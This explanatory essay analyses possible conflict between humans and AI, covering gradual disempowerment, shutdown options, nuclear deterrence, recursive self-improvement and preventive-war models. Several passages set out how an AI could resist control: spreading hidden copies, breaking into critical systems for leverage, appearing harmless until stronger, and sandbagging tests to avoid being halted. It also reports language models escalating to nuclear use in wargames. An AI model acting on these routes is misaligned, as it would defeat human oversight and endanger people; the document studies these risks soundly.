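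In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies produce what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, most of the money now spent on wages goes elsewhere, and companies have less reason to produce what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that depends on their labour.

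People may see this coming and still fail to prevent it. A company that insists on close human oversight could lose to a faster competitor that doesn't. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave employers short of skilled workers and give them another reason to automate. Voters might demand laws to protect human work, but the companies that gain from automation could use their growing wealth to influence the laws and public opinion.

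Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people may be as rich as ever but have a shrinking share of economic influence. If human incomes doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, people's share of income would fall from 100% to 2%. In the harsher one, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. The researchers think this could end in extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. Making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, because companies and states could still direct obedient systems towards ends that most people didn't choose.

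Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that gradual disempowerment could happen but point out that delegating work to AI doesn't amount to it. People who can still overrule an AI, replace it, or change the institutions that use it have a realistic way to regain control. Whether people can still do these things is a fair test, though they could lose some of these abilities without anyone taking them away. The managers of the port, for example, would keep the legal right to replace their AI long after they had lost the staff to do it.

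Another criticism, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that several gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume AI keeps advancing throughout. Progress in AI needs stable power supplies, investors and customers. If millions of people lost their incomes, the resulting recession or unrest could cut off the money for new chips while people still had enough influence to change course.

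States that live on oil revenue offer some evidence about how governments behave when they don't need their citizens' taxes. Several Gulf monarchies fund themselves this way and allow their people little say. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a stable democracy before it found any and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a government loses one incentive to answer to its citizens. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need them at all.

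Gradual disempowerment could happen even if p were well below 1, because AI would only have to be cheaper and better than people at most work, which is a lower threshold than being able to defeat them in a war. Competing AI systems could also leave people without influence even if no system or group of systems dominated the world.

### Who can switch AI off today

By the same tests, humans have a very strong position over present AI systems, because they can stop these systems without the systems' consent. A developer can halt a training run, withdraw a model from its customers and delete the copies it holds. The data centre's owner can disconnect the machines, the local electricity supplier can cut the power, and a government can order any of them to act.

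Stopping an experimental model may waste some computing time and delay a product, while withdrawing one that thousands of businesses use could interrupt all of them. Switching off every large AI system would be far more expensive, and each company would worry about falling behind competitors that kept theirs running. Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Nobody can be sure of deleting every copy, although a copy still needs a computer to run on.

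In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three ways the United States might be able to respond, alone and at short notice, if an AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. The options are to damage electronics on the ground with nuclear explosions in space, shut down the global internet, or release specialised AI to hunt the rogue system. He finds that none is likely to be reliable.

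All three could do great harm to the people they are meant to protect. The explosions could wreck power grids, and other nuclear states could mistake them for the start of a war. Shutting down the internet would disrupt essential services, and the shutdown probably wouldn't be complete. The hunting AI could also escape control. Vermeer points out that an electromagnetic attack makes sense only if it hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to keep fighting. If the AI had shielded robots and backup copies, people could lose the electricity and communications they need while the AI recovered.

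These conclusions apply to a harder case than the one people face now. Vermeer assumes a rogue AI that can function without human maintainers, and he leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, though he expects them to be an important part of any overall strategy. An escaped AI that still needed human technicians would be much easier to defeat, because people could search for it and disconnect it one site at a time. If its chips were failing and it couldn't replace them, delay would favour the humans.

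People would have to identify an AI as the attacker before they could cut off its computers. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on exercises in which participants played the president's top security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was responsible emerged as a key need, because it would shape the international response. A government that wrongly blamed a rival state could start a war and would leave the AI with its computers.

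### Does control of infrastructure decide the outcome?

Controlling infrastructure isn't enough for complete dominance. The people who operate a national grid could black out their country, but they don't rule it. They depend on the rest of the country for food and wages, and the police could arrest them and put others in charge. An AI that operated the grid would have a similar problem as long as it needed chips from human factories and people could retake the control rooms. Humanity controls almost all the infrastructure behind AI today and still lacks complete dominance, because a general shutdown would be expensive and might not be complete.

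A side does not need to control infrastructure before a conflict starts in order to win. An AI with no robots or power stations could win by persuading or paying the people who had them. To make its victory last, though, it would need supplies that no surviving opponent could cut off, unless it could achieve all its goals before the power failed.

An AI could secure those supplies with its own machines, which would let it do without people altogether, or by controlling human workers so thoroughly that they couldn't organise a strike. If it relied on human workers, it might rule them for centuries, but it would have to keep some of them alive and provide them with land, food and energy.

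## Whether the weaker side can still inflict serious damage

An AI population that no longer needed human workers might still leave people alone if it would suffer more damage in attacking them than victory was worth. This threat could deter an attack even if people had no chance of winning.

France built its nuclear force in the 1960s on the reasoning that, although it could not defeat the Soviet Union, it could threaten to destroy several Soviet cities, and conquering France wasn't worth that loss. *The Manhattan Trap* argues similarly that the United States today might eventually win an all-out war with China but isn't willing to lose a major American city in the process.

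Retaliation doesn't have to be certain to deter an attack either. Suppose an attacker is sure to win (p = 1), values victory at 100, and would lose 2,000 if its rival retaliated. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 5%, since 5% of 2,000 is 100. An attacker that is 90% sure it can destroy all its rival's weapons should still hold back, because a 10% chance of retaliation means an expected loss of 200.

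### Weapons that survive a first attack

A country's weapons are a poor deterrent if an attacker can destroy them before anyone fires them. Nuclear powers therefore keep some where they are hard to find, mainly on submarines and mobile land launchers. Strategists call these secure second-strike forces. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider this kind of deterrence a central reason the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. In 1990 the two governments agreed to give priority to weapons that could survive a first strike, so that neither would have an incentive to strike first.

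To neutralise such forces, a superior side would have to find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers, stop the order to retaliate from reaching any that were left, or intercept the missiles they fired. It could combine these methods so that none had to work perfectly, but together they would have to prevent almost all retaliation.

Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 60% chance of destroying all ten. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.9% chance against each. Missile defence has the same problem. If the defence has a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 incoming warheads, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through.

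In reality the chances wouldn't be independent. A sensor that could detect one submarine could probably detect others of the same design, while a countermeasure that worked against it once might work every time. The attacker would therefore rely on a few new technologies it had never used in war.

The stronger side also cannot be sure of blocking the order to retaliate, because governments have prepared for this. British submarine commanders carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case an attack destroys the government. The Soviet Union built the "dead hand" system to make retaliation possible even if its leaders were dead.

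### Could superintelligence disarm a nuclear power?

*The Manhattan Trap* quotes a 2024 prediction about advanced AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher: "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." He expects AI systems to make decades of military progress in a few years. Better sensors could then find submarines and mobile launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with superior technology routed a large Iraqi army and lost few soldiers. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison supports his claim about conventional war much better than his claim about deterrence.

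Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also thinks a large AI lead could undo deterrence. He points out that a successful strike on a rival's nuclear forces could start and end a great-power war within hours, leaving the loser unable to retaliate.

In OpenAI's *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) use undersea sensing to show why speed matters. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast, so that by 2040 the field would have advanced by a century. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class nuclear submarines. Before the last one was first deployed, sensing technology would already be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected for the end of its service life.

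The factor of ten is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues stress how uncertain the technology is. They also apply the speedup only to the search. If the submarines' owner had similar AI, its research on quieter engines and better decoys would speed up too. But new submarines would still take years to build, which could leave a dangerous gap even between two countries with equally good AI.

*The Manhattan Trap* accepts, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and sets out two conditions this would require. First, military capability would have to increase extremely fast or discontinuously. Otherwise rivals could build their own systems and keep up, or see the danger coming and interfere. Second, superintelligence would have to undermine existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones.

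Meeting only one condition isn't enough. A sudden leap in drones and missile accuracy would not remove the threat of retaliation if submarines stayed hidden. A slow improvement in finding submarines might eventually remove it, but the other side would have time to respond. AI that spread gradually through the economy, as earlier industrial technologies did, would probably be too slow to meet the first condition.

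### Reasons to doubt it

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set out both sides of the dispute. The political scientist James Fearon, one of the doubters, argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find or intercept nuclear weapons, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. For example, a defender might use decoy submarines that an attacker would have to tell apart from real ones. Espionage might also make any lead short-lived, and AI could make some nuclear forces harder to destroy.

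In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon expects nuclear powers to remain vulnerable to one another, but also thinks AI could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more actors. If so, advances in AI could give weaker sides new ways to do serious damage, even while making the strongest side stronger.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) write that an attacker would have to reduce the damage it expects from retaliation to a level it considers acceptable, even if it couldn't stop every missile. They think this would require several demanding technical conditions to hold at once, and report that another researcher, Coates, finds it unlikely that sole possession of powerful AI would be enough. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official,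 take a similar view in an interview with Rodriguez. Its title says that AI "won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)".

All these judgements assume technology that people can imagine today. Rendall and colleagues warn that humans speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power could be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. A gorilla couldn't have predicted the rifle. This is a good reason not to rule out a disarming attack, but not a reason to think one is likely, since greater intelligence doesn't make every imaginable weapon possible.

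Human uncertainty about whether an attack would work wouldn't necessarily protect anyone, because deterrence depends on the attacker's own doubt. If a superintelligence had good evidence that it could find every submarine, disagreement among human experts would not make it hesitate. It might also be overconfident, in which case the weapons could survive and still fail to prevent a war.

### When the opponent is an AI

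States deter one another by threatening people and places that the other side's leaders want to protect. An AI might have no cities, families or civilians, so people would have to threaten something else it valued, such as its data centres, its chip factories or its progress towards its goals. Losing one copy might mean little to an AI if other copies would continue the same project.

Goldstein points out that data centres may be inside human cities, so humans who attacked them could kill large numbers of their own civilians. This makes a threat to bomb them harder to believe than a threat to bomb an enemy's military base. People could cut the power instead if they still controlled the sites, but they most need a deterrent when they have lost that control.

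Governments' ability to damage an AI also depends on where its data centres are. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If an AI had taken over data centres in both countries, the two governments would do much better to cooperate, each dealing with the sites on its own territory.

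The AI could also survive through copies elsewhere, which would be its equivalent of hidden submarines. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could easily spread copies through the internet, as computer viruses do. If people destroyed 99.9% of 100,000 copies, 100 would be left. But a surviving copy can't necessarily retaliate, and 100 copies on slow, isolated machines might lack the speed or access to do much harm.

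Hidden copies could be more useful to an AI while it is the weaker side. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could gain leverage by breaking into critical systems or stealing sensitive information. People would then have to weigh the harm it could do before deciding whether to shut it down. The AI would have an advantage here because humans have many more obvious things to lose.

To deter people, though, an AI would have to convince them that the threat was real. Nuclear powers can let others know they have submarines while keeping the submarines' positions secret. But an AI that revealed its access to a power grid would give engineers a reason to look for that access and remove it. If the AI kept its access secret, people wouldn't know they had anything to fear and might shut it down.

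### Stopping places in a war

Two sides may be able to keep a war limited even after deterrence fails. In the Korean War, China and the United States fought each other without attacking each other's homelands. Goldstein thinks humans and AI would find such restraint unusually difficult because they would lack focal points, the obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognise.

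The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. If several people are offered a prize for all naming the same positive number without consulting one another, they tend to choose 1, only because each expects the others to notice it. Coastlines, national borders and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons can work the same way during a war. Each side can see where the other has stopped, and can stop there too without a formal agreement.

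Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Both do best if both hold back, but holding back is risky. With these payoffs, a side should do it only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same, and a focal point can give it that confidence.

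Many existing focal points depend on symmetry. For example, each side spares the other's cities partly because its own cities are exposed. But if any AI system could join the fighting, there might be no AI civilians for humans to spare in return. An AI might also have no territory with a recognisable border. The line between biological and conventional weapons would protect only one side, since a disease can't infect a computer.

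Humans could try to create the missing symmetry. Goldstein suggests keeping civilian and military AI systems clearly separate, or giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. He also takes up an idea that the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1955. Humans could publish a "price list" matching each human city to a particular group of computers, so an AI would know exactly what it would lose by destroying the city.

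People could list which computers they would disable in response to each harmful act by an AI. This would deter the AI only if it cared enough about those computers and people could still reach them. The list would also need frequent revision, because a group of computers that made up a tenth of the AI's capacity one year might be a tiny part of it a few years later.

### The same damage to a larger economy

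Suppose people can destroy 40 data centres before an AI stops them. If the AI has 100 data centres of equal size, it loses 40% of its capacity. If its economy is a thousand times larger, with 100,000 data centres, it loses 0.04%. If the AI's economy doubled every year, it would make up the first loss in about nine months and the second in about five hours.

As in Fearon's model, though, deterrence depends on the size of the loss relative to the prize. If victory would give the AI enough land and energy for only 30 more data centres, losing 40 would leave it worse off at either size. But the prize may grow too. If better technology let the larger AI run 30,000 data centres on the same land and energy, losing 40 would no longer be much of a deterrent.

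Patell and Guest see a similar problem with financial penalties for breaking promises. A sum that seems enormous today could be trivial to a government whose economy had grown massively with the help of AI.

Whoever controls an AI's electricity supply can do more damage as the AI's output grows. The same would be true of anyone able to exploit a weakness shared by all its data centres. If they all ran the same faulty software, an attack that disabled 40% of 100 data centres might also disable 40% of 100,000. The damage would also grow in proportion to output if the AI had instead made each of its original 100 data centres a thousand times as productive, because destroying 40 of them would still remove 40% of its output.

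An AI could reduce these risks by spreading out, using several kinds of software and building separate supply chains. This would make it somewhat less efficient, and it would have to find the common weaknesses before its opponents did. A large AI economy made of identical parts could be easier to cripple than a smaller, more varied one, so the number of data centres is a poor guide to how much damage people could do.

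### How AI models respond to nuclear threats

A threat also has to influence the opponent's decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

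On every turn, both models assessed the crisis and predicted the other's next move. Each then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The two sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

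At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. At least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to that level.

The threats usually failed to make the opponent back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, from alerts to strikes, for which he could see what happened next. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of them, and after only 18% of those that reached the level of tactical nuclear use. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the starting line, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

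The results are better evidence of how models play a crisis game than of what they would do with something real at stake. Every game ended with a decisive winner, so a model could win by escalating, while a real nuclear war might leave no winner. Some scenarios encouraged boldness by telling a player that its opportunity might not come again. Only models played, so the games can't show whether people would have conceded more often under the same rules. However, Payne cites an earlier experiment in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

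The games also bear on Goldstein's worry about focal points. All three models treated the first use of nuclear weapons as a special threshold, so AI systems that learn from human writing may recognise some of the same stopping places as people. But the models often crossed that threshold and treated all-out nuclear war as the real limit. Two sides can therefore recognise the same threshold but disagree about whether to stop there.

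GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. Without one, it usually held back, and it lost all four games against the other models even though it had the larger nuclear force. Its opponents had learned that it wouldn't use its weapons. With a deadline, it won six of eight games. Twice, it destroyed Gemini just after Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would show its usual restraint.

Humans could have the same problem as GPT-5.2 in the open-ended games. They might have weapons that could badly damage an AI and still gain no leverage from them, because the AI expects people to refuse to bomb data centres in their own cities.

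## How a lead grows, whether it lasts, and what happens before it is large

An AI population that is only slightly stronger than its human opponents has to take their threats seriously, but the same threats may do little to deter it once it has grown a thousandfold. How long people can deter it depends on how quickly it grows and on whether they also become stronger, which they can do by using AI tools.

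### From a lag to a gap

Suppose two parties both double their capability every four months, and one is four months ahead. The leader is then always twice as capable as the follower. If it were two years ahead, it would be 64 times as capable, because two years contains six doublings. These ratios stay constant as both parties grow, but the absolute difference in capability doubles every four months. The leader's chance of winning therefore stays the same if the contest success function depends on the ratio, and rises if it depends on the difference.

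The table shows how many times as capable as the follower the leader is when the follower starts two years later.

| Years after the leader starts | Both double every four months | Leader doubles every four months, follower every six | Both start by doubling every four months but share a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
| 4 | 64 | 256 | 13 |
| 6 | 64 | 1,024 | 1.2 |

With unequal growth rates, the ratio doubles every year indefinitely. In the last column, neither party can exceed 1,000 times its starting level, and each party's growth slows as it nears that limit. The leader slows first, so the follower catches up.

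Two AI projects that use similar methods could plausibly share a ceiling on their capability, but people who used no AI would have a much lower one. If those people stayed at a capability of 1 while the AI levelled off at 1,000, the ratio would settle at 1,000. So a limit on AI progress helps people only if it is low, or if they have their own AI that can reach it.

### How much of a lead is enough

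A lead can give one side dominance without growing forever. In the ratio form with a decisiveness of 2, a tenfold advantage in strength gives a 99% chance of winning. If capability doubles every four months, a side has that advantage when it is about 13 months ahead. For the same chance of winning with a decisiveness of 1, the leader would need a 99-fold advantage, or a lead of about 27 months. With a decisiveness of 0.5, it would need to be more than four years ahead.

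These lags apply only if the two sides have equal resources. A leader with a tenth of its opponent's resources would need another 13 months to make up the difference. If the ceiling on capability were low enough, the leader might never reach the threshold, however early it started.

A permanent lead is harder to achieve. In the table's last column, the leader keeps a tenfold advantage until shortly after the fourth year, and two years later has almost none. To stay ahead, it would have to use its lead while it lasted, perhaps by seizing the follower's data centres or preventing the follower from building more. A later discovery might also raise the ceiling and restart the race, so the leader would have to control who could make such discoveries.

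### Can AI research speed itself up?

A leader could grow faster than everyone else if its AI helped to build better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Some people use the term for any AI contribution to AI research and others only for fully autonomous progress, as two economists point out in a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities.

The same two economists and seven others wrote a longer paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They study a more precise possibility, which they call self-sustaining acceleration, where progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed the same. Better algorithms would make AI more capable, and more capable AI would find better algorithms.

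The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show that it might not, because researchers usually find the easy improvements first. If each generation of AI did research 10% faster but the next improvement took 20% more work, progress would slow even if machines did all the research.

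They measure the strength of the loop by multiplying three numbers:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability

Each number is an elasticity, roughly the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if their product is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5. For acceleration to sustain itself, the remaining number, the effect of capability on research productivity, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

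Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents arrived, which makes the product about 0.6. Each improvement then leads to a further 0.6 of an improvement, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original. Even a loop that can't sustain itself can therefore speed up progress a great deal. They also think the 9% is rising.

The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. One of the published figures they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be more than enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

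The 9% also relies largely on researchers' estimates of their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported about 4 times for its own staff. Code is easier to count, and Favaro and Clark of Anthropic report that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, though. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff moved from writing code themselves to copying snippets from chatbots, and then to using agents that write whole files.

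Spending on coding agents has also risen. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use cost almost nothing in February 2026 and about $600 by late August. He guesses that the steepest rise came when staff gained access to GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows how much researchers used the agents, but not how much faster their research progressed.

A direct test by METR had more modest results. It was based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and METR estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, then tried to improve a highly optimised version and made only small contributions. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) start from the common observation that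 AI picks only the low-hanging fruit, and compare such agents to a robot that helps with an apple harvest.

Even if the loop became strong enough, it might not stay that way. If AI speeds up only part of the work of training a model, the rest soon limits progress, as physical tests do in a weapons project. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Shortages of data, chips or experimental results could also end a growth spurt. OpenAI used an estimated 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, so AI with brilliant ideas might have to wait to test them.

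AI might also improve quickly at AI research and slowly at everything else. Algorithms are easy to test, because a program's speed can be measured, while a plan for winning over an army is much harder to check. A huge lead in algorithm design would raise p only slightly unless it also produced better weapons, robots or persuasion.

The METR note concludes that none of these bottlenecks has overwhelming evidence behind it, so a long and rapid acceleration remains possible. It might also be hard to notice at first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. When the number is above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. At 1.05, the effect would take about 14 cycles to double, so self-amplification could begin long before anyone saw progress speed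 up. Fast progress doesn't prove that self-amplification has begun, since more money and chips can also speed up progress.

In the extreme case, which Cunningham and colleagues call an intelligence explosion, capability would become infinite within a finite time. Even a small lag would then produce an enormous gap. Suppose capability is proportional to 1 divided by the months remaining until that point, and the follower is four months behind. The leader is only 1.1 times as capable with 40 months to go, but 5 times as capable with one month to go and about 41 times with three days to go. Real growth would hit some limit before capability became infinite, but the leader might already have crossed the threshold for dominance.

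### When an early lead feeds itself

Ordinary investment could also widen a lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models competition between a leading and a following economy that both use AI able to do all human work. The model tracks the gaps in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in the hardware that runs it. Some versions add a gap in other capital, such as buildings and machinery. Together these gaps determine the gap in income.

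Each gap tends to close as the follower copies technology or builds data centres. But each gap also helps widen the others. Wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI, better AI encourages wider use, and higher income pays for more hardware. In Sytsma's terms, the leader has a "decisive economic advantage" when this feedback keeps widening the gap and the follower can no longer restore the balance.

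Suppose the gaps in quality and use would each shrink by 20% a year on their own, but each gap also widens the other. If hardware is plentiful, the gaps grow only if the product of these two effects is greater than 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. If each effect is 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If each is 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the leader pulls away, even though its AI does nothing to speed up AI research.

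Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with random values for these effects and head starts of 3 to 24 months. In about a fifth of them, the follower was on course to catch up. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was on course to widen, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the two economies converged.

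Technological leads reinforced themselves in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. This is partly because five-eighths of all runs started with a self-reinforcing lead. Sytsma drew the strength of the effect evenly from -0.3 to 0.5, and any positive value makes a lead in technology grow by itself. A range with fewer positive values would have produced fewer extreme gaps, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The equations also put no limit on the gap. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap might become very large but would stop growing.

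He also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Strong restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12% of runs with it. Limiting the markets where the leader could use its AI was much less effective in both cases.

Sytsma assumes that people keep control of the AI in both economies, and he doesn't claim that the richer economy could force the other to obey. His model would apply to a conflict between humans and AI only if an AI population could earn money, keep it and buy hardware. People own nearly all the hardware today, so much of this feedback works in their favour.

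### Attacking before the other side is ready

A leader might not need a large economy if it could disable its rival quickly. In the model by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two AI systems with their own goals appear one after the other. The earlier system starts planning an attack as soon as it can, and the later one starts planning a defence. The earlier one prevails if

attack time < lag + defence time

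In their first numerical example, the lag averages 60 units of time, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3. The leader needs 6 units and the follower isn't safe until 63, so the leader is almost certain to win. In their second example, the lag is 15, an attack takes 30 and a defence still takes 3. The follower is safe after 18 units, before the leader can finish an attack. With the random variation they assume, the leader has only a 0.3% chance of winning.

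The size of the capability gap doesn't appear in the inequality, although a more capable system might attack or defend faster. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assume that the two systems take equally long to become dangerous, so this period cancels out. In their model, an attack permanently disables any opponent without a finished defence, and a finished defence always works, so a day's difference in timing can decide the outcome. In a real conflict, a partial defence might still limit the damage.

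Faster research wouldn't change the winner if it shortened the lag, the attack time and the defence time by the same factor. In the case with a lag of 15, making everything ten times as fast gives a lag of 1.5, an attack time of 3 and a defence time of 0.3, so the follower is ready after 1.8 units, still before the attack. But the lag might depend on how long the follower needs to build a data centre. If that kept the lag at 15 while the other two times fell, the attack would come after 3 units and the follower wouldn't be ready until 15.3.

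Whether attack is faster than defence may depend on how much effort each side puts in. Suppose a computer system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find one at random. There is only a 1 in 100 chance that the defender has found the flaw the attacker will use. If both sides keep searching until they have found all 100, the defender can fix every one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite earlier research suggesting that cyber conflict favours attackers when both sides invest little, but may favour defenders as investment grows.

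In later versions of the model, the leader attacks only if it expects to gain by it. Suppose it values victory at 100 and peace at 60. It then needs more than a 60% chance of success if a failed attack leaves it with nothing, but only more than a 20% chance if failure still leaves it with 50. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. A system has more reason to defend itself if it doesn't know whether it is ahead or if it has several rivals.

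Unlike the follower in this model, people can prepare before any hostile AI exists. If a defence takes 100 days and people start 90 days before the AI begins planning a 30-day attack, they finish 20 days before the AI does. But they can do this only for attacks they can foresee.

### Fighting before the balance shifts

Before one side is far ahead, the two may pass through a period of comparable strength, which can be more dangerous than a stable balance. The side that is losing ground may prefer to fight while it can still win, and the rising side can't convincingly promise to be generous later. Fearon identified this problem, and the political scientist Robert Powell developed the idea in 2006. Both wrote about states, but Goldstein thinks the problem is especially likely to arise between humans and AI.

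In an example with two rounds, one unit is at stake in each, and a war destroys a fifth of it in both rounds. Whoever wins a war in the first round keeps what remains in both. Humans have a 0.9 chance of winning now but expect it to fall to 0.1 by the second round.

If humans fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in each round, or 1.44 in total. If they keep the peace, the AI can offer them at most the whole unit in the first round. In the second round, war would be worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the AI, so the AI would leave humans at most 0.28. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.28 to humans, and they do better to fight now.

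The AI could expect only 0.1 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.16 from this war. Suppose it promised humans all of the first unit and half of the second. Humans would get 1.5 and the AI 0.5, and both would be better off than in a war. But in the second round, nothing would stop the AI from breaking its promise and demanding at least 0.72.

If humans' chance of winning starts at 0.6 instead, fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.96 to them, while peace could be worth up to 1.28. A slower shift also makes peace easier. If humans start at 0.9, peace can be worth at least as much to them as fighting now, as long as their chance in the second round is 0.3 or more.

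More rounds strengthen the case for war, because the winner keeps everything for longer. Suppose a side's chance of winning is 0.6 in the first round and 0.1 in each of the next ten. Fighting now is worth 11 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 5.28, while peace is worth at most 1 + 10 × 0.28 = 3.8. If people valued the distant future highly, even a fairly risky war could look better than waiting.

The calculation depends on people seeing the shift coming. If they expect their chance of winning to stay at 0.9, they have no reason to fight early and may discover their mistake too late. An AI that expects to become stronger therefore has a reason to avoid a fight and appear harmless. Humans might also be too divided or too reluctant to start a war, even if it would serve their interests by this calculation.

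### Halting, and knowing when to halt

People could avoid the power shift without a war by stopping the AI from becoming stronger. If their chance of winning stayed at 0.9 in the two-round example, they could insist on at least 0.72 in the second round, where they would otherwise get at most 0.28.

Mohseni models this choice as one humans face after a first period of cooperation. They can halt the development of more capable and independent AI and keep their existing deal, or let it continue and make a new deal with a stronger AI. They halt if they expect to get less from the new deal. If one level of AI independence or bargaining power makes them halt, any higher level does too.

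Halting can be wasteful too. Suppose the two sides now produce 10 units, of which humans get 4. More capable AI would raise output to 100 but leave humans only 2, so humans halt. Both sides would be better off if the AI promised humans 10 units and kept 90. In Mohseni's model, a promise the AI couldn't break would prevent all such losses, and so would an AI that cared enough about people. Mohseni thinks people should arrange such promises early, while they still have leverage, because a more capable AI might find ways around whatever was supposed to enforce them.

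To halt in time, people also have to know how capable the AI is. If they would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, such a system has a reason to do badly on tests deliberately, which is known as sandbagging. If it values being allowed to continue at 100 and testers have an 80% chance of catching it, hiding its capability has an expected value of 20, so it hides if it would lose less than that by doing so. Mohseni finds that under these conditions all highly capable systems hide their capability, provided such systems are rare enough that humans wouldn't halt AI development without evidence from the tests.

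The result also applies to well-meaning systems, because they may think they could do more good if people let them continue. Catching an AI hiding its abilities would therefore be weak evidence that it was hostile. However, Mohseni measures alignment by how much the AI cares about human welfare, and an AI could care about that without being honest. An AI with a strong aversion to deceiving people might do its best on the test even if that led to a halt.

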